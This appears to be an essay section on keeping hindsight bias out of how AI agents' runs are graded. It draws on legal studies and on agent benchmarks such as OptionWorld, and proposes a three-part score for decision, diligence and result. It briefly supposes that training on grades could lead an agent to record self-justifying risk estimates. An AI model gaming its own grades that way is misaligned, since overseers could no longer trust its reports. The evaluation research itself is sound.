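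A third group also heard the judge warn that hindsight is always 20/20 and ask them to think of other ways events might have turned out. The instruction made almost no difference, and 56.0% of the group held the city liable. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that the students may not have done what the judge asked. In earlier studies that reduced the bias, people had to give reasons for other outcomes, not just imagine those outcomes. A written instruction to an AI judge may be just as unreliable, since the note on decision quality that Nakayashiki tested helped some models and not others.

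The verdicts changed much more than the students' estimates of the risk. The averages that Kamin and Rachlinski report combine to an estimated risk of about 9% for the planning meeting and 13% for the trials. By the earlier formula for a reasonable shift, that rise would be justified if the students' uncertainty about the risk had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, which is plausible after half an hour of conflicting testimony. But the 10% threshold lay between the two averages, so a modest shift reversed many verdicts. A pass-or-fail rubric for agents could likewise turn a small shift in a grader's estimate into a different grade.

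Rachlinski (2000), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*, argues that courts can't get people to judge past risks without bias, and that they adapt in two ways. Sometimes they keep later facts out of the trial, such as a company's repairs after an accident, though this also excludes some relevant evidence. In other cases, they apply a standard that existed before the harm, as when they clear a doctor who followed customary practice.

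A fixed standard can make people too cautious. Eighteenth-century English courts protected trustees who bought investments on an approved list, which at first contained only government bonds. Trustees tended to stick to safe investments with low returns. An agent that earns full marks for completing a fixed list of checks would likewise have little reason to ask whether each check was worth running, or to run any that the list left out.

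### Five ways to keep the result out of the grade

The simplest way to hide later facts is to cut the transcript between the action under review and its result, as in the *Counsel* study of AI judges. In the backup case, the grader would read as far as the command that deletes the old table but not the row count that follows.

The grader should still see everything that happened before the action. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of an officer who shot a driver while clinging to the side of his moving car. The lower courts had considered only the two seconds before the first shot. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected these "chronological blinders", because earlier events known to an officer can make a suspect's behaviour look more or less threatening. It did not decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts. The same question arises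 for an agent that cut off long messages at step 3 and so missed a warning it needed at step 10.

Someone also has to decide where to cut the run. If an engineer cuts a failed run at the deletion because that is where the data were lost, the grader can infer from the cut which step to suspect. A rule set in advance, such as cutting after every irreversible command, avoids this. Cutting after every step is safer still, but for a 20-step run the grader would read 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps instead of 20.

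Another option is for the grader to commit to a written verdict on the decision before seeing the result. After seeing it, the grader may write a second verdict, with reasons for any change. The second verdict may be better, for instance if the loss leads the grader to notice a warning that the agent had read but the grader had missed. But if the company keeps only the second verdict, the outcome can affect the grade as much as if there had been no first one. Keeping both takes extra time and shows how far the result changed the grader's mind.

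Asking graders to record a risk estimate before they learn the result takes less work but is weak by itself, because people in the flood and intersection experiments revised their estimates once they knew the ending. The recorded estimate has to be binding or come from someone who never learns the result. The grader can then put it into Hand's formula. If the estimate is wrong, the error affects lucky and unlucky runs alike, so comparing them won't reveal it. An agent could also record its own estimate before acting, but training on the grades might teach it to write whatever number makes its choice look justified.

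Showing the grader several possible outcomes worked better in those experiments. Kamin and Rachlinski's result suggests that the form should make graders write down how a successful run could have failed, or how a failed one could have succeeded. But two endings shown side by side may look equally likely, when an agent that checks the backup keeps the data 49 times out of 50. Showing 49 good endings and one bad one would be more accurate, but only someone who knows the odds could prepare that set.

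The most resource-intensive option is to restore the environment's saved state several times and let the agent continue from the same point each time, which gives a range of results instead of one. This requires an environment that can save its state, which rules out most actions in the real world. Any hidden facts in the saved copy also stay the same in every rerun. A few reruns aren't enough, because an agent with an even chance of success will fail three times in a row one time in eight.

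### OptionWorld

*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these methods in a test of AI personal assistants. Each of its eight simulated worlds covers 60 days of someone's life and contains 24 problems, such as an insurer listing a paid premium as unpaid. The agent has to notice the problems itself and deal with them before their deadlines. Six systems each went through every world three times, which gave 3,456 attempts at individual problems.

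Each attempt receives six yes-or-no scores. The table shows how often two of the systems earned each one.

| Score | What earns it | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source access** | Opening a relevant record | 85.1% | 86.8% |
| **Risk hypothesis** | Identifying the specific problem | 80.7% | 58.9% |
| **Grounded discovery** | Already having the evidence for that judgment | 78.5% | 50.7% |
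| **Timely discovery** | Reaching the supported judgment in time | 77.8% | 50.2% |
| **Intervention** | Taking a suitable action that the recipient accepts | 68.6% | 28.0% |
| **Success** | Later feedback that confirms the result | 61.6% | 23.6% |

The third score keeps hindsight out of the assessment of the agent's judgment. An agent gets no credit for a correct guess on day 8 if it receives the evidence only on day 12.

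Two AI reviewers separately review a chronological record that omits the agent's identity, its earlier scores and the labels for final outcomes. For each judgment or action they accept, they must cite evidence that the agent already had at the time. After they seal their reviews, a program adds the outcomes and matches each one to the action that produced it.

In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro noticed that a receipt listed a commercial software plan while the account showed a personal one. It asked the licensing desk to reconcile them. The desk returned the request because it lacked a case reference, and a corrected request resolved the discrepancy. The reviewers judged both requests sound but gave credit for the result only to the second.

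In a subset of 33 runs, the reviewers agreed on 99% of decisions about whether the agent had recognised a problem and had evidence for it, and on 92% of decisions about whether its action was suitable. This agreement doesn't show that sealing made the verdicts fairer, because two reviewers can share a bias.

The scores also don't show lucky successes. Each score from the third onward requires the one before it, so an unsupported action can't earn credit for success however well it turns out. In another part of the same DeepSeek run, the simulator accepted a change to a tax record, but both reviewers found that the evidence didn't support the tax status the agent had chosen. The agent therefore scored 0 for both intervention and success. This scoring is reasonable for measuring competence, but a developer who wants to know how often bad decisions turn out well needs to record the result separately.

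Repeated attempts show that a single result can reveal little. DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 112 of the 192 problems. Not all of this variation was luck, since the model found the same conflict in a pension record in all three runs but acted to protect the user in two and waited for another record in the third.

Zhang and colleagues also restarted some failed runs from saved points. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to work out the terms of a contractor's buyout but had not looked up facts it could have retrieved with a permitted tool. It failed all three reruns from that point. When the researchers supplied the facts, it succeeded in all three reruns, and in two of three when they presented the same facts in a differently arranged table. Although there were few reruns, the results suggest that the agent could use the facts and had mainly failed to look for them.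 Rerunning with added facts can therefore help a grader distinguish a failure to look for information from a poor decision.

### How the result leaks back in

The reviewers in *OptionWorld* still read the agent's own notes, which may describe results. In the backup case, an agent might write "40 rows are missing, I should have tested the backup" ten steps after the deletion. A reviewer who read that note would learn of the loss even if the final outcome label were removed. Deleting every such remark is risky because the agent's notes are often the best evidence of what it believed. It is safer to end the transcript before the remark when grading the deletion, and to include the remark when grading the agent's attempt to repair the damage.

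Graders can infer the result from how runs were chosen, before reading them. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors would decide on negligence without knowing the outcome, but note that jurors would probably still realise there had been an accident. Similarly, a reviewer who receives transcripts only after data losses knows how each one ended. A label such as "flagged" may be enough to influence an AI judge, since the judges that Brown and colleagues tested often abandoned correct verdicts after reading one false sentence about an earlier review.

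Mixing in successful runs helps keep the reviewer from grading unlucky agents more harshly than lucky ones. In the earlier example, 56 of 1,000 migrations lost data. If the reviewer receives those 56 and 56 successful runs in random order, with each transcript cut after the deletion, the reviewer can't tell which agents were unlucky. But half of this batch failed, compared with 5.6% of all runs, and a reviewer who knows this may become stricter with everyone. Choosing runs at random avoids that problem, but it takes about 1,000 transcripts to get about 56 losses.

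### Graders who see less than the agent did

Hiding too much from a grader causes the opposite error. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared the same AI judges with and without the material that a model's answer had to be consistent with. Without it, the judges saw only the answer and sometimes the question.

In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The model answered that the passages it had retrieved did not contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

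A more capable judge did not make up for missing sources. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on a set of factual claims, using an accuracy measure on which guessing scores 0.5. The best judge without the sources scored 0.587, while the worst judge with them scored 0.775, although the judges' prices differed at least tenfold.

A judge that hasn't seen an agent's instructions can do harm when the agent acts on its feedback. In a test of following instructions, a model's answers met 84% of the requirements at first, but only 70% after the model revised them using feedback from such a judge. Simply telling the model to revise raised the figure to 87%. Feedback from a judge that saw the user's request but not the specific requirements lowered the figure nearly as much as feedback from the judge that saw neither. A company would create the same problem if it hid the agent's rules from the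 grader along with the result.

But the grader doesn't need everything. The most relevant 11% of the source material preserved 98% of a judge's ability to find errors. For the backup case, the status report and the page of documentation with the odds might be enough. The person who picks the excerpts should not know how the run ended, or they may include a warning that the agent never saw.

Giving a grader a model answer is riskier than giving it the source. When Kumar and colleagues put a correct reference summary of a news story beside the original article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. It may have treated acceptable differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer. But an agent can often complete a task in several reasonable ways, so a reference run could lead a grader to mark down a sound choice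 just because it is different.

These experiments tested written answers rather than long agent runs, and most of the numerical predictions from Kumar and colleagues' theory failed. Their measurements still agree with what Mohammadi found for a judge that saw only the request and the final reply.

### A three-part score for the backup case

A grader could combine these ideas by scoring three things separately. The scheme below illustrates this for the backup case, but it is not an established standard.

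- **Decision:** was the action acceptable given the information the agent had? Suppose the company has a written rule that an agent may delete a table only if its evidence puts the risk of loss at 5% or less.
- **Diligence:** did the agent seek further information whenever it was worth more than it cost? Hand's formula gives the test, with the cost of looking as B.
- **Result:** did the data survive?

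If the table is again worth $100,000, the status check is worth $18,000 and costs almost nothing. Once an agent has read "complete", the restore test is worth about $2,440, as before.

| What the agent did before deleting the table | Decision | Diligence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checked and read "complete"; no restore test available** | Pass (2.4% risk) | Pass | Data survive |
| **Checked and read "complete"; no restore test available** | Pass (2.4% risk) | Pass | Data lost |
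| **Skipped the check** | Fail (20% risk) | Fail | Data survive |
| **Skipped the check** | Fail (20% risk) | Fail | Data lost |
| **Read "complete" and omitted a restore test costing $500** | Pass (2.4% risk) | Fail | Either |
| **Read "complete" and omitted a restore test costing $10,000** | Pass (2.4% risk) | Pass | Either |
| **Read "failed" and deleted the table anyway** | Fail (certain loss) | Pass | Data lost |

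The first four rows combine good and bad decisions with good and bad results. In each pair, the result changes only the last column. The two restore-test rows could come from identical transcripts and differ only in how serious the delay is. The agent in the last row looked for the right information and then ignored it, so it needs a different fix from an agent that never looked.

To produce these scores, the grader would first read the transcript up to the deletion, along with any documentation the agent had read, and record a final verdict on the decision. The grader would then receive a list of what else the agent could have consulted and how much effort that would have taken, and record a final verdict on diligence. Access records like those in *GroundEval* could supply part of the list. Finally, a program would add the result.

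The company should not add the parts together. An agent that skips the check fails both of the first two parts, so a total would count one lapse twice. Adding the result would make the grade depend partly on luck again. The first two parts are more useful for deciding whether to trust the agent with another migration. The result belongs in the incident record and helps test whether the documented odds are still right.

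The scheme depends heavily on the 5% rule and the documented odds, and most real runs have neither. Two careful graders who estimate the same risk at 4% and 6% would reach opposite verdicts on the decision, much as a small change in the estimated flood risk reversed verdicts on the city. If each grader records the estimate with the verdict, readers can at least see how close the estimate was to 5%.
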